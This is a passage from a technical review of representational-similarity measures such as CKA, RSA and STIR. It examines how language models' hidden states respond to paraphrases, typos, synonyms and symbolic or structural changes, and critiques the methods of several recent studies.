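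$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\, d(a_i, v_i) < \min\{d(a_i, c_i),\ d(v_i, c_i)\}\,\big]$$

Every hidden state is scaled to length 1 before the distance d is measured, so d ranks pairs from most to least similar in the same order as cosine similarity. If all three distances were equally likely to be the smallest, the success rate would be one third. A rate below one third means wording affects the distances more than meaning does. Rizwan and colleagues found that failures caused by shared wording became less common in later layers but did not disappear.

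The success rate shows which kind of difference is larger, so it doesn't establish which kind the model uses. When a triplet fails, a later layer could still use the difference in meaning, because that difference may lie along a direction that contributes little to the distance.

### Removing what the groups share

CKA can also miss a failure because of differences between topics. Suppose a layer separates two topics along its first unit, at +10 and −10, and two meanings along its second unit, at +1 and −1. A transformation leaves the first topic unchanged but swaps the two meanings in the second topic.

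| Topic and meaning | Anchor | Variant | Anchor minus topic average | Variant minus topic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First topic, meaning 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| First topic, meaning 2 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Second topic, meaning 1 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Second topic, meaning 2 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

In the unit-based form of CKA, the first unit contributes 400² to the numerator, and the second contributes nothing because the agreement in one topic cancels the disagreement in the other. The denominator is 400² + 4², so matched CKA is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. The score is nearly perfect even though the transformation reversed the meanings for half of the inputs.

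A third grouped score subtracts each topic's average before computing CKA:

$$R = \mathrm{CKA}(\tilde A, \tilde V), \qquad \tilde a_i = a_i - \bar a_{t(i)}, \qquad \tilde v_i = v_i - \bar v_{t(i)}$$

Here t(i) is the topic of anchor i, and the bars mark averages over all anchors or all variants on that topic. Only the second unit is left, and R is 0.

| Score | Shift of (10, 0) | Meanings swapped in one topic |
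|---|---|---|
| Matched CKA | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Average distance to own anchor and to others | 10 and 10.13 | 1 and 13.7 |
| Variants nearest to their own anchor | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| CKA after subtracting topic averages | 1 | 0 |

For the shift, R treats all four inputs as one topic and does not detect the change. Matched CKA detects neither failure, and the average distances do not detect the swapped meanings. Only the count of nearest anchors detects both failures. The count is coarse, but it takes little work and can detect problems that an average does not.

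Subtracting averages has a precedent in Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They argued that two networks can look alike only because both preserve similarities already present in the input. Their method takes a Gram matrix K for each layer and another, $K_0$, for the raw inputs, and removes as much of $K_0$ from K as a regression can explain:

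$$K' = K - \alpha K_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle K, K_0\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

They then set any negative eigenvalues of K′ to zero, rescale the result and compute CKA as usual. They tested this on 20 pictures by comparing the first layers of two image networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. Uncorrected CKA was 0.99 for this pair, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. The correction lowered the scores to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the more plausible order.

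A larger test checked whether the scores of 50 pairs of separately trained networks stood out from those of networks with random weights. In the fourth of eight blocks, every pair stood out with corrected CKA, while none or 28% did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% stood out with either version. The correction therefore helps mainly in early layers, where the input's own structure is strongest.

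If the table $K_0$ has 1 for each pair of inputs on the same topic and −1 for each pair on different topics, this method also gives 0 in the example with swapped meanings. When there are many topics at unequal distances, a single coefficient α cannot remove every difference between them, but subtracting each topic's average can.

Subtracting averages can create false similarity. Acevedo and colleagues show an example where subtracting averages directly from pairs of sentences introduces a spurious signal. In an extreme case, subtracting the average of each anchor a and its own variant v turns the anchor into (a − v)/2 and the variant into −(a − v)/2. These differ only in sign, so the anchors and variants have identical Gram matrices and CKA is 1 whatever the model does. Each topic therefore needs several anchors, and the anchors and variants need separate averages.

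Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of sentences with the same grammatical pattern, leaving out the sentences they were testing. They then removed from each test sentence only the component of its hidden state along this average. As a control, they did the same with the average of a different, randomly chosen pattern. When they represented sentences by an average over tokens, this control lowered the similarity between grammatically matched sentences less than removing the matching average did, at every layer. The matching average therefore captured something specific to the pattern.

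Small topics also inflate the debiased score. With two anchors per topic, subtracting the topic's average leaves two hidden states that are exact opposites. Both Gram matrices then have a large negative entry in the same off-diagonal position, and debiasing does not remove it. With 250 topics of two anchors each and 4,096 features of equal variance, two unrelated layers would have a debiased score of about 0.89. Larger topics reduce the problem, and shuffling the variants within each topic gives the correct chance level. The example has too few inputs for this test, since half of its possible shuffles give a score of 1 and the other half give 0.

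### Small changes barely lower CKA

CKA is also insensitive to any small change in the hidden states. Let X be the centered activation matrix of the anchors and X + E that of the variants. The Gram matrix $K = XX^\top$ then changes by

$$\Delta = XE^\top + EX^\top + EE^\top$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and K + Δ. For a small change, the angle is at most about $\lVert \Delta \rVert_F / \lVert K \rVert_F$, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. Halving the change therefore divides the largest possible drop in CKA by about four.

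To get the size of the drop, ignore the last term of Δ, which is much smaller than the others. The norm of the other two terms is at most $2\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\lVert E \rVert_F$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of K and cannot exceed $\lVert K \rVert_F$. Substituting this into θ²/2 gives

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \;\le\; \frac{2\lVert E \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

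The denominator uses $X^\top X$ because $K$ has the same norm. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) derives the same bound by expanding the CKA formula and showing that the first-order terms in the numerator and denominator cancel.

For the square with corners at (±1, ±1), stretching the first unit by 100% lowers CKA by 0.14. A 10% stretch lowers CKA by 0.0045, and a 1% stretch lowers it by 0.00005.

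The bound on the drop in CKA grows with the number of directions a layer effectively uses. It is $2\sqrt{D}$ times the squared size of the change relative to the layer, where D is the participation ratio defined earlier. If D is 4, a 10% change can lower CKA by at most about 0.04, and a 1% change by at most about 0.0004. If D is 100, the limit for a 10% change is 0.2. A score of 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence of stability in a layer dominated by a few directions than in one that uses many. A change may also not lower CKA at all, since a rotation can move every hidden state and leave CKA at 1.

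Converting scores to angles makes small differences easier to compare. CKA scores of 0.999 and 0.996 look nearly the same, but their angles are 2.6 and 5.1 degrees. If paraphrases scored 0.999 and meaning-changing controls scored 0.996, the controls would have changed the arrangement about twice as much as the paraphrases did.

### The choice of groups can outweigh the choice of measure

Every score so far is computed from inputs and groups chosen in advance. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much these choices affect a conclusion. They used speech, where an independent standard exists. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position in a plane, so the expected distances between vowels can be computed without the models under test.

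The study compared 27 representations in 15 languages with this standard. The representations included trained speech models, simple spectral features that involve no learning, and networks with random weights. Each row of the activation matrix was the average of all recorded instances of one vowel category. The main score was RSA with rank correlation.

The English data had 28 vowel categories. The researchers repeatedly drew a random subset of these categories and computed how much higher a trained speech model scored than the spectral features.

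| Categories in each subset | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | |

The number of categories hardly changes the average gap, but with five categories the result depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks. Two random choices of five gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about a third of such choices would put the spectral features ahead of the trained model. Using only sets of five about as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced the variation by only about a fifth.

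The spread shrinks quickly as the subsets grow, partly because two subsets of 20 out of 28 must share most of their categories. The paper's title is therefore too strong for large sets. In English, the RSA and Procrustes distance rankings of the 16 trained and spectral representations had a correlation of 0.64. Rankings from two random choices of five categories had a correlation of 0.31, which rose to 0.84 for choices of 14. Changing the categories therefore altered the ranking more than switching between these two measures when five categories were used, but less when 14 were used.

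Merging categories had a more systematic effect. Reducing the 28 English vowel categories to 12 raised every representation's score, by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest and 0.03 for the six strongest. A stability test that puts synonyms, paraphrases and reorderings into one "same meaning" family could likewise make weak models look better.

A summary of the chosen set cannot replace the full list. Four statistics describing how well a subset covered the vowel space explained only about a tenth of the variance in the gap. Khaous and Wisniewski recommend reporting the categories one by one. For a stability test, this means publishing the anchors and variants, and repeating the analysis on random subsets of topics to check whether an effect depends on only a few of them, such as five out of twenty.

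Their results on subsets and merging come only from English vowels, so the sizes may not carry over to sentences. Part of the argument also concerns rows that average many inputs, whereas in matched CKA each row is a single input. The researcher therefore doesn't have to decide how to pool inputs, but the choice of inputs still matters.

### Letting one model choose the changes

In all these tests, a person decides which changes should not matter. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) instead let a reference network determine which inputs count as the same, then tested whether a target network also treats them as the same. They call this measure STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations).

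1. Take a set of pictures X and compute the reference's hidden states for them.
2. For each picture, start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until the reference's hidden state is almost the same as for the original. This gives a second set, X′.
3. Run both sets through the target and compute linear CKA between its two activation matrices.
4. Repeat with new sets and average the scores.

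With $m_1$ for the reference and $m_2$ for the target, the measure is

$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \text{average of } \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big), \quad \text{where } m_1(X') \approx m_1(X)$$

Ordinary CKA cannot show whether two networks share invariances, because it only uses hidden states for inputs the researcher already has. Two networks' hidden states for 1,000 photographs can be arranged in the same way and still change differently when the photographs are altered in a way the set doesn't include. Ordinary CKA also gives a pair of networks the same score in both directions, even when only one shares all the other's invariances. For example, a network that produces the same hidden state for every input shares all the invariances of any other network, but the other network need not share all of its invariances.

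Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of small image classifiers with the same design but different random seeds. Some had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny harmful changes to a picture.

| Reference | Target | STIR | Ordinary CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.61 and 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.93 and 0.94 | 0.94 |
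| Adversarial | Ordinary | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.41 | 0.54 |

For pairs with the same kind of training, the table gives STIR in both directions. The two ordinary networks looked almost identical under CKA but shared far fewer invariances than the adversarially trained pair. Their predictions on the generated pictures support this result. The ordinary pair agreed on the class 52% of the time in one direction and 35% in the other, compared with about 90% for the adversarial pair.

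The scores depend strongly on which matching inputs the search finds. When Nanda and colleagues searched for pictures whose hidden states matched in the reference model but differed as much as possible in the target, STIR fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained ones. The ordinary search also starts from random pixels, so its results may have little relevance to changes that occur in real photographs. And because STIR uses linear CKA, it would not detect a shift that affected all the generated pictures equally.

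Gradient descent can adjust pixels gradually, but it can't turn one word gradually into another. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, therefore restricted the search to synonyms or to typos that swap letters inside a word. From the allowed edits, a step-by-step search looks for the version x′ of a text x that changes the reference's output probabilities least. Their main score is the share of texts for which the target also keeps its predicted label:

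$$\text{Hard-SCoPE}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \text{share of texts with } y_{m_2}(x) = y_{m_2}(x')$$

The two models may give a text different labels, as long as the edit changes neither label. A second version, Soft-SCoPE, gives a text less weight if the edit changes the two models' probabilities by different amounts or in different directions.

In judging whether film reviews were positive, BERT was 93% accurate and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it, was 89.5% accurate. These figures don't show that DistilBERT shared much less of BERT's stability under typos than under synonym changes. Rawal and Toneva also compared five sizes of BERT. Larger models tended to stay stable under synonym changes chosen for smaller ones, but small models were less stable under changes chosen for the largest.

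That pattern may partly reflect how stable each target is in general. A model that gives every text the same label has a Hard-SCoPE of 1 with any reference, and a larger model's predictions may change less often, whichever synonyms are used. Comparing the score with the target's stability under randomly chosen synonyms would separate the two explanations. The models are also small and old by current standards.

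Rawal and Toneva tested outputs, but the same search could work on hidden states. For each anchor, it would search a large set of checked paraphrases for the one that moves the reference's hidden state least. Matched CKA and the count of nearest anchors could show whether the target's hidden states also stay stable under those paraphrases, with randomly chosen paraphrases as the control.

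## Stability under linguistic changes

Five studies from 2026 measured how typos, synonyms and paraphrases that preserve a sentence's meaning affect a language model's hidden states. Paraphrases often moved the hidden states further than small changes in meaning did, because a paraphrase usually replaces more words. Hidden states are stable under rewording mainly along particular directions and in some layers, and the studies partly disagree about which layers.

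### Typos, replaced words and shuffled tokens

Chan and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They replaced characters at random, replaced characters with neighbouring keys to imitate typos, replaced tokens at random, replaced whole words at random, swapped words for synonyms, and shuffled the tokens within one stretch of text. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, but report CKA for each layer only for GPT-2.

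CKA between clean and damaged text generally fell as the damage rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed comparatively high for shuffling. The outputs followed a similar order. In the table, output divergence is the share of the generated text one would have to edit to turn the clean text's output into the damaged text's output. Surprise is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is 3.92 for clean text.

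| Change | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% | Surprise at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The same rate damages far more words when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error, and at 30% the chance is 83%. Replacing 5% of characters therefore damages nearly as many words as replacing 30% of words, and the output divergence is about the same, at 0.54 and 0.57. Much of the apparent harm from typos, in CKA as well as in the outputs, probably arises because the study counts them per character rather than per word.

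Shuffling also has an advantage, although it keeps the number of tokens the same. The hidden states before the first edit are identical in both versions. If the shuffled stretch covers 30% of the text and is placed at random, about 35% of the tokens come before it on average, whereas random replacement at the same rate leaves only about two tokens before the first edit. So the high CKA for shuffling doesn't show that GPT-2 is insensitive to word order. Scoring only the tokens from the first edit onwards would be fairer.

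Before computing CKA, Chan and colleagues removed the five features with the most variance in the clean text. This reduces the influence of outliers but leaves in any feature that becomes extreme only in the damaged text. They also used ordinary CKA. If they scored each 128-token text separately, the chance-level formula given earlier implies that unrelated hidden states in the smallest GPT-2 could score as high as 0.86.

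Chan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by comparing HotFlip, an attack that picks replacement tokens to make the text as surprising to the model as possible, with random replacements at the same positions. When 30% of tokens were replaced, HotFlip lowered CKA more than the random replacements did and raised surprise to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random replacements. How far the hidden states move therefore depends on more than the number of tokens replaced.

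The study has no CKA scores for Qwen2.5, but it does estimate the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, which is the number of directions in which they vary locally. Substituting synonyms changed this number comparatively little. This is weak evidence of stability, because intrinsic dimension can stay the same while every hidden state moves. Some synonyms may also not have fitted the sentence, because they came from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists synonyms for each sense of a word.

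### Separating paraphrase from change of meaning

In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) looked for directions in which hidden states move when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. They built 1,400 groups of inputs, with 57,400 sentences in total, and took the last token's hidden state from nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Each group has an anchor sentence, 20 paraphrases of it, ten sentences that change one detail and ten sentences on another topic. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" and one sentence with a changed detail is "What is the national currency of France?".

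For each group and layer, they subtract the anchor's hidden state from each variant's, which gives a displacement Δ. They summarise the displacements in two tables:

$$S_{\text{para}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i^{\text{para}} (\Delta_i^{\text{para}})^\top, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Delta_j^{\text{mean}} (\Delta_j^{\text{mean}})^\top$$

They then look for directions v in which the ratio of the two kinds of movement is largest:

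$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{mean}}\, v}{v^\top (S_{\text{para}} + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer has two units. Paraphrases produce an average squared movement of 4 in the first unit and 0.25 in the second, while changes of meaning produce 5 and 2. The first unit moves more than the second when the meaning changes, but it moves almost as much under paraphrase, so its ratio is only 1.25. The second unit has a ratio of 8, which makes it the better indicator of a change in meaning.

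Dasgupta and colleagues keep the 32 directions with the highest ratios. The part of a hidden state along these directions is the invariant part, and the rest is the nuisance part. In the one Llama example they show, the ratios generally rise with depth, and the separation is strongest in the middle to late layers.

This search uses only ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning from each group, while most of the models have about 4,000 features. The displacements from ten paraphrases span at most ten dimensions, so they provide no evidence about how paraphrases behave in the thousands of others. A direction can get a very large ratio just because none of those ten paraphrases moved the hidden state along it. The results therefore depend on tests with sentences that the search did not use, and Dasgupta and colleagues set aside half of each group for these tests.

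In one test, the difference between the average hidden states of two groups had only 1% to 2% of its squared length in the nuisance part. This shows that the kept directions contain the differences between topics. Showing that they exclude the effects of paraphrase would also require measuring how much of the movement between paraphrases lies in those directions.

Dasgupta and colleagues report that principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance, missed roughly 30% to 70% of the difference between two groups, while their method missed at most 1.4%. This gap is puzzling. With ten changes of meaning, at most ten directions can have a ratio above zero, and all of them lie in the space spanned by the 21 sentences used in the search. PCA on those sentences with 32 directions would keep that entire space, so it should miss about as little as their method,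 or less. Their calculation may have used more data than the description implies. Until someone explains the gap, these percentages are weak evidence.

The swap test is more informative. It replaces one part of the anchor's hidden state with the same part from another sentence, continues the model's computation, and measures the change in next-token probabilities. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

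| Part replaced | Taken from | KL divergence, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A paraphrase | 0.034 to 0.052 |
| Invariant | A changed meaning in the same group | 0.337 to 0.427 |
| Nuisance | A paraphrase | 0.118 to 0.149 |
| Nuisance | A changed meaning in the same group | 0.109 to 0.138 |

Taking the invariant part from a sentence with another meaning changes the predictions eight to ten times as much as taking it from a paraphrase, as its name suggests. Swapping the nuisance part between paraphrases changes the predictions about three times as much as swapping the invariant part does, so most of the effect of rewording on the next token seems to come through the nuisance part. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably still contains some meaning. Taking it from an unrelated group changed the predictions less than taking it from a paraphrase,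 with values of 0.014 to 0.105 in three example groups. This is odd, because an unrelated sentence should differ at least as much in wording.

The method's apparent selectivity depends on whether it uses the last token or an average over tokens. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the two at layer 3 of four models. The ratio of the effect of changed meanings to that of paraphrases was higher with the average in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but lower in Mistral. In Qwen it was about 55 with the average and 5 with the last token.

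### One set of directions for all sentences

*Invariant Features in Language Models* finds a separate set of directions for each group of sentences, so the directions for a group about France may not work for sentences about calculus. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, therefore trained a single set of 256 directions, which they call atoms, for all 1,400 groups in their data. They trained the atoms to reconstruct how the hidden state moves when the meaning changes, using at most 32 atoms for each change, and penalised any response to paraphrases. The data has eight styles of paraphrase, such as casual, technical and passive, and seven types of change in meaning. They tested the last token's hidden state in seven models.

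Their main score compares how strongly the atoms respond to the two kinds of change. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix A, it is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert A^\top \Delta^{\text{mean}} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert A^\top \Delta^{\text{para}} \rVert^2 \text{ in the same group}}$$

A value above 1 means the atoms respond more to a change of meaning than to a paraphrase. The scores ranged from 1.05 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B to 2.05 in GLM-4-9B. The separation is much weaker than the swap test suggested. One likely reason is that these changes of meaning are all small edits, whereas half of those in the earlier study switched to another topic. Another is that one set of directions has to work for every group.

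Random directions favour no kind of change, so their selectivity roughly compares how far the whole hidden state moves. It was between 0.57 and 0.86, which means that paraphrases moved the last token's hidden state further than changes of meaning did in all seven models. This may be because changing "dolphins" to "whales" in "Describe the conservation of dolphins" alters one word, while a casual or passive rewrite can alter most of the sentence, including its ending.

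Even the trained atoms respond more to paraphrases than to some changes of meaning.

| Change of meaning | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | GLM-4-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1.69 | 4.82 | 3.57 | 3.80 |
| Time | 1.46 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 2.32 |
| Intent | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| Quantity | 0.91 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Relation | 0.81 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Attribute | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
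| Entity | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An average score above 1 can thus hide that replacing an entity is harder to distinguish from rewording than adding "not" is. In DeepSeek-MoE, only negation and changes of time score above 1.

How far hidden states move also depends on the style of paraphrase. Passive rewrites moved Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states about 1.6 times as far as question rewrites did, again using random directions as a rough measure of total movement. Grouping all paraphrases into one family would hide this difference.

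The atoms partly carry over to new material. Selectivity was between 0.96 and 1.76 on groups held out from training, and it stayed above 1 in every model on held-out paraphrase styles. Training five times from the same starting point gave similar sets of atoms, but only 24% to 47% of individual atoms had a close match (cosine above 0.9) in another run. The space the atoms span is therefore more reliable than any single atom. Different starting points might reduce the agreement between runs.

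Ahtesham and Zhong also counted how often a paraphrase lies nearest to its own anchor, the measure that detected both failures in the previous section's example. With 1,400 anchors, a random guess would be right 0.07% of the time. The nearest anchor was the right one for 29% to 46% of paraphrases using the atoms, depending on the model, and for 20% to 29% using the same number of PCA directions. The hidden states identify a paraphrase's group far better than chance, but most paraphrases still lie closer to some other anchor.

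The atoms have a modest effect on outputs. Removing up to 32 active atoms from the hidden state of a sentence with changed meaning moved the model's predictions towards those for the anchor, reducing the KL divergence between them by a median of 7% to 29%. Removing inactive atoms of the same total size had almost no effect. The atoms also leave about half of the squared movement unexplained. They therefore only partly describe how these models encode changes of meaning.

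### The pull of shared words

Rizwan and colleagues directly tested whether shared words outweigh shared meaning. Each of their triplets counts as a success only if an anchor sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to a distractor with similar wording. For example, the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" has the paraphrase "The building contains the parked motorcycle" and the distractor "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

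This triplet comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 image captions with changes to objects, attributes or relations. The other source is CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that provided 125,000 triplets. The models included Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without training to follow instructions. They also included two embedding models, which have extra training to place texts with similar meanings close together.

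Averaging over tokens generally worked better than using the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. The way these prompts end may partly explain the gap. One anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", its paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and its distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". The anchor and the distractor end with the same word, which makes their last-token states more similar for reasons unrelated to meaning. On SugarCrepe++, where nearly all the captions in the paper's examples end with a full stop, the two methods often performed comparably.

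The embedding models separated paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly on CounterFact, where the distractor names another person or place. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and did poorly when only an attribute or relation changed. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that training for similarity rewards using the easiest clue, which is often an obvious difference in the things mentioned.

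This result need not contradict *Invariant Atoms*, where entity changes were the hardest to separate from paraphrase. The embedding models were trained specifically to pull paraphrases together, and the two studies use different sentences and paraphrases. How hard a change is to detect depends on the kind of change, the model's training, and how heavily the paraphrase rewords the sentence.

Instruction tuning made little difference to success rates up to about the middle of the network. After that, success rates rose faster in the instruction-tuned models. Even in the last layers, many SugarCrepe++ triplets failed in both kinds of model.

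The failures affect BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality that uses hidden states to compare a summary with a text. Rizwan and colleagues used it to score real summaries and distractors that copied much of the document's wording without summarising it. In 64% of cases, the distractor scored at least as high as the real summary.

When a triplet fails, a later layer may still be able to use the difference in meaning. Applying the triplet test within directions like those in *Invariant Features in Language Models* would show whether that difference is missing or only outweighed.

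### Grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3

Paraphrasing a sentence usually changes its grammar as well as its words. Acevedo and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in these studies at 671 billion parameters. They used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", along with paraphrases and translations.

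They didn't use CKA, because earlier work had found its signal very weak with so many dimensions. Their score takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set of hidden states and finds its rank among the neighbours of the matching sentence in the other set. With N sentences and an average rank of r, computed in both directions, the score is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2r}{N}$$

The score is 0 for unrelated sets and almost exactly 1 if the nearest neighbours always agree. With 2,000 sentences, even a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300, so the score measures fairly coarse agreement.

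For sentences that share only their grammar, similarity was high from the first layers and changed little with depth. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. Translations followed a similar pattern. The early layers reflect the words and their order, which are what differ most between a paraphrase and the original.

To isolate meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the component along this average from the hidden states of the English sentence and its English paraphrase. The similarity between the paraphrases fell sharply, mostly in the central layers, and it fell less when they instead removed the component along an unrelated sentence's average. Shared English vocabulary cannot easily explain this result, since the translations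 contain hardly any English words. The result is the best evidence in these five studies that paraphrases share something beyond their wording.

Removing the average for meaning barely changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the average for grammar lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that grammar also contributes to meaning, for example by showing which noun is the subject.

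They also tested what could still be read from the hidden states, by classifying a sentence's grammatical pattern and by finding its paraphrase among the three nearest candidates. The table gives the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the hidden states | Grammar classified correctly | Paraphrase in the nearest three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Average for meaning | 85% | 66% |
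| Average for grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Average for another sentence's meaning | 85% | 83% |
| Average for another grammatical pattern | 81% | 85% |

Removing grammar made paraphrases easier to find, even though it had lowered their similarity score. Both results are possible because the similarity score compares the arrangement of the originals with that of the paraphrases, while finding a paraphrase depends on how close it is to its own original. Grammar may contribute to both arrangements, but a difference in grammar moves a paraphrase further from its original. A study that reported only one of these results could conclude that grammar helps stability or that it harms it, depending on which one it reported.

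Other language models wrote the sentences, and none is longer than ten words, so the results may not hold for longer or more natural text. The two averages also account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a hidden state, even in the central layers. The rest may include grammar and meaning that simple averages do not capture.

### Which layers are most stable

| Study | Hidden state | Score | Depth at which meaning stands out from wording |
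|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Every token, by position | CKA | No conclusion about depth |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | Last token | Ratio of movements | Middle to late layers |
| Ahtesham and Zhong | Last token | Selectivity of atoms | Varies by model, often the middle layers |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Average of all tokens, or last token | Triplet success | Late layers, with a dip at 40% to 60% of depth |
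| Acevedo and colleagues | Last three tokens | Neighbour ranks | Central layers until just before the last |

Paraphrase studies generally find the most stable representations of meaning after the earliest layers. The main exception is in *Invariant Atoms*, where selectivity in LLaMA was already 1.83 at layer 4 and peaked at 1.91 at layer 8. In Falcon, it rose from 1.31 at layer 4 to 1.91 at layer 12, then fell to 1.05 at layer 28. Gemma's was 14.03 at layer 4, but Ahtesham and Zhong discount this value because the model responded so little to paraphrases there. Selectivity is divided by that response, so it can be high even when the response to meaning is not strong.

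The two studies disagree most clearly about the middle of the network, where Acevedo and colleagues found paraphrases most alike and Rizwan and colleagues found a dip. This is partly because they tested different models. When Acevedo and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B, one of the models in the triplet study, the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 and then dipped. The tests also differ in difficulty. Two paraphrases can have similar neighbours among 2,000 sentences on many subjects, yet each can be closer to a distractor that differs by one word than to the other paraphrase.

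Averaging over tokens may add to the dip. Rizwan and colleagues included the first token, which can make the average depend on text length, as described earlier. A distractor that changes one word usually matches the anchor's length better than a paraphrase does. This can't fully explain the dip, because a similar one appeared in a model that reads the whole text at once, where the first token may behave differently. Repeating the triplet test without the first token would show how much of the dip remains.

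No two of these studies use the same score on the same kind of hidden state, so we cannot compare their numbers to tell which model is most stable under rewording. Gemma 3 12B would be a good first model for a direct comparison, since two of the studies already include it. Running the triplets and the paraphrase pairs through it, choosing tokens the same way and computing both scores for each dataset, would separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of the score.

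## Stability under symbolic and structural changes

Symbolic and structural changes are narrower than paraphrases. A paraphrase changes words, grammar and length all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these changed the hidden states. A symbolic change replaces the tokens that stand for things but keeps the rule that connects them. A structural change alters the order, grammar or framing of a text but keeps most of its words.

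| Kind of change | Original | Changed version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic: variable names | total = price + tax | x = y + z | The computation |
| Symbolic: vocabulary | cat dog dog cat | oil pig pig oil | Which positions hold the same word |
| Symbolic: answer format | Give the opposite of "hot" | Pick the opposite of "hot" from four options | The relation |
| Structural: order | The old sailor mended a torn net | The sailor old mended a torn net | The words |
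| Structural: framing | A question on its own | The same question after an instruction to answer like a pirate | The question |

Researchers have found signs of stability under both kinds of change, but most of their controls leave a simpler explanation open.

### One rule in two vocabularies

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* tests the most thorough form of renaming, replacing every word, on sequences that follow six rules about repetition. In the rule ABBA, for example, the first word matches the fourth and the second matches the third, so "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow it. The CKA comparison used 50 sequences per rule in each vocabulary and paired sequences that followed the same rule. The CKA score rose in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, showed a similar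 pattern.

Shared words cannot explain the score, but sequence length can, because three of the rules produce three-word sequences (ABA, ABB and AAB) and the other three produce four-word sequences (ABAB, ABBA and ABBB). If one direction separated short sequences from long ones in both vocabularies and held 30% of a layer's variance, while 100 directions that the vocabularies don't share split the rest evenly, linear CKA would be 0.95. The study's RBF kernel would give a different number, but length would raise that score too.

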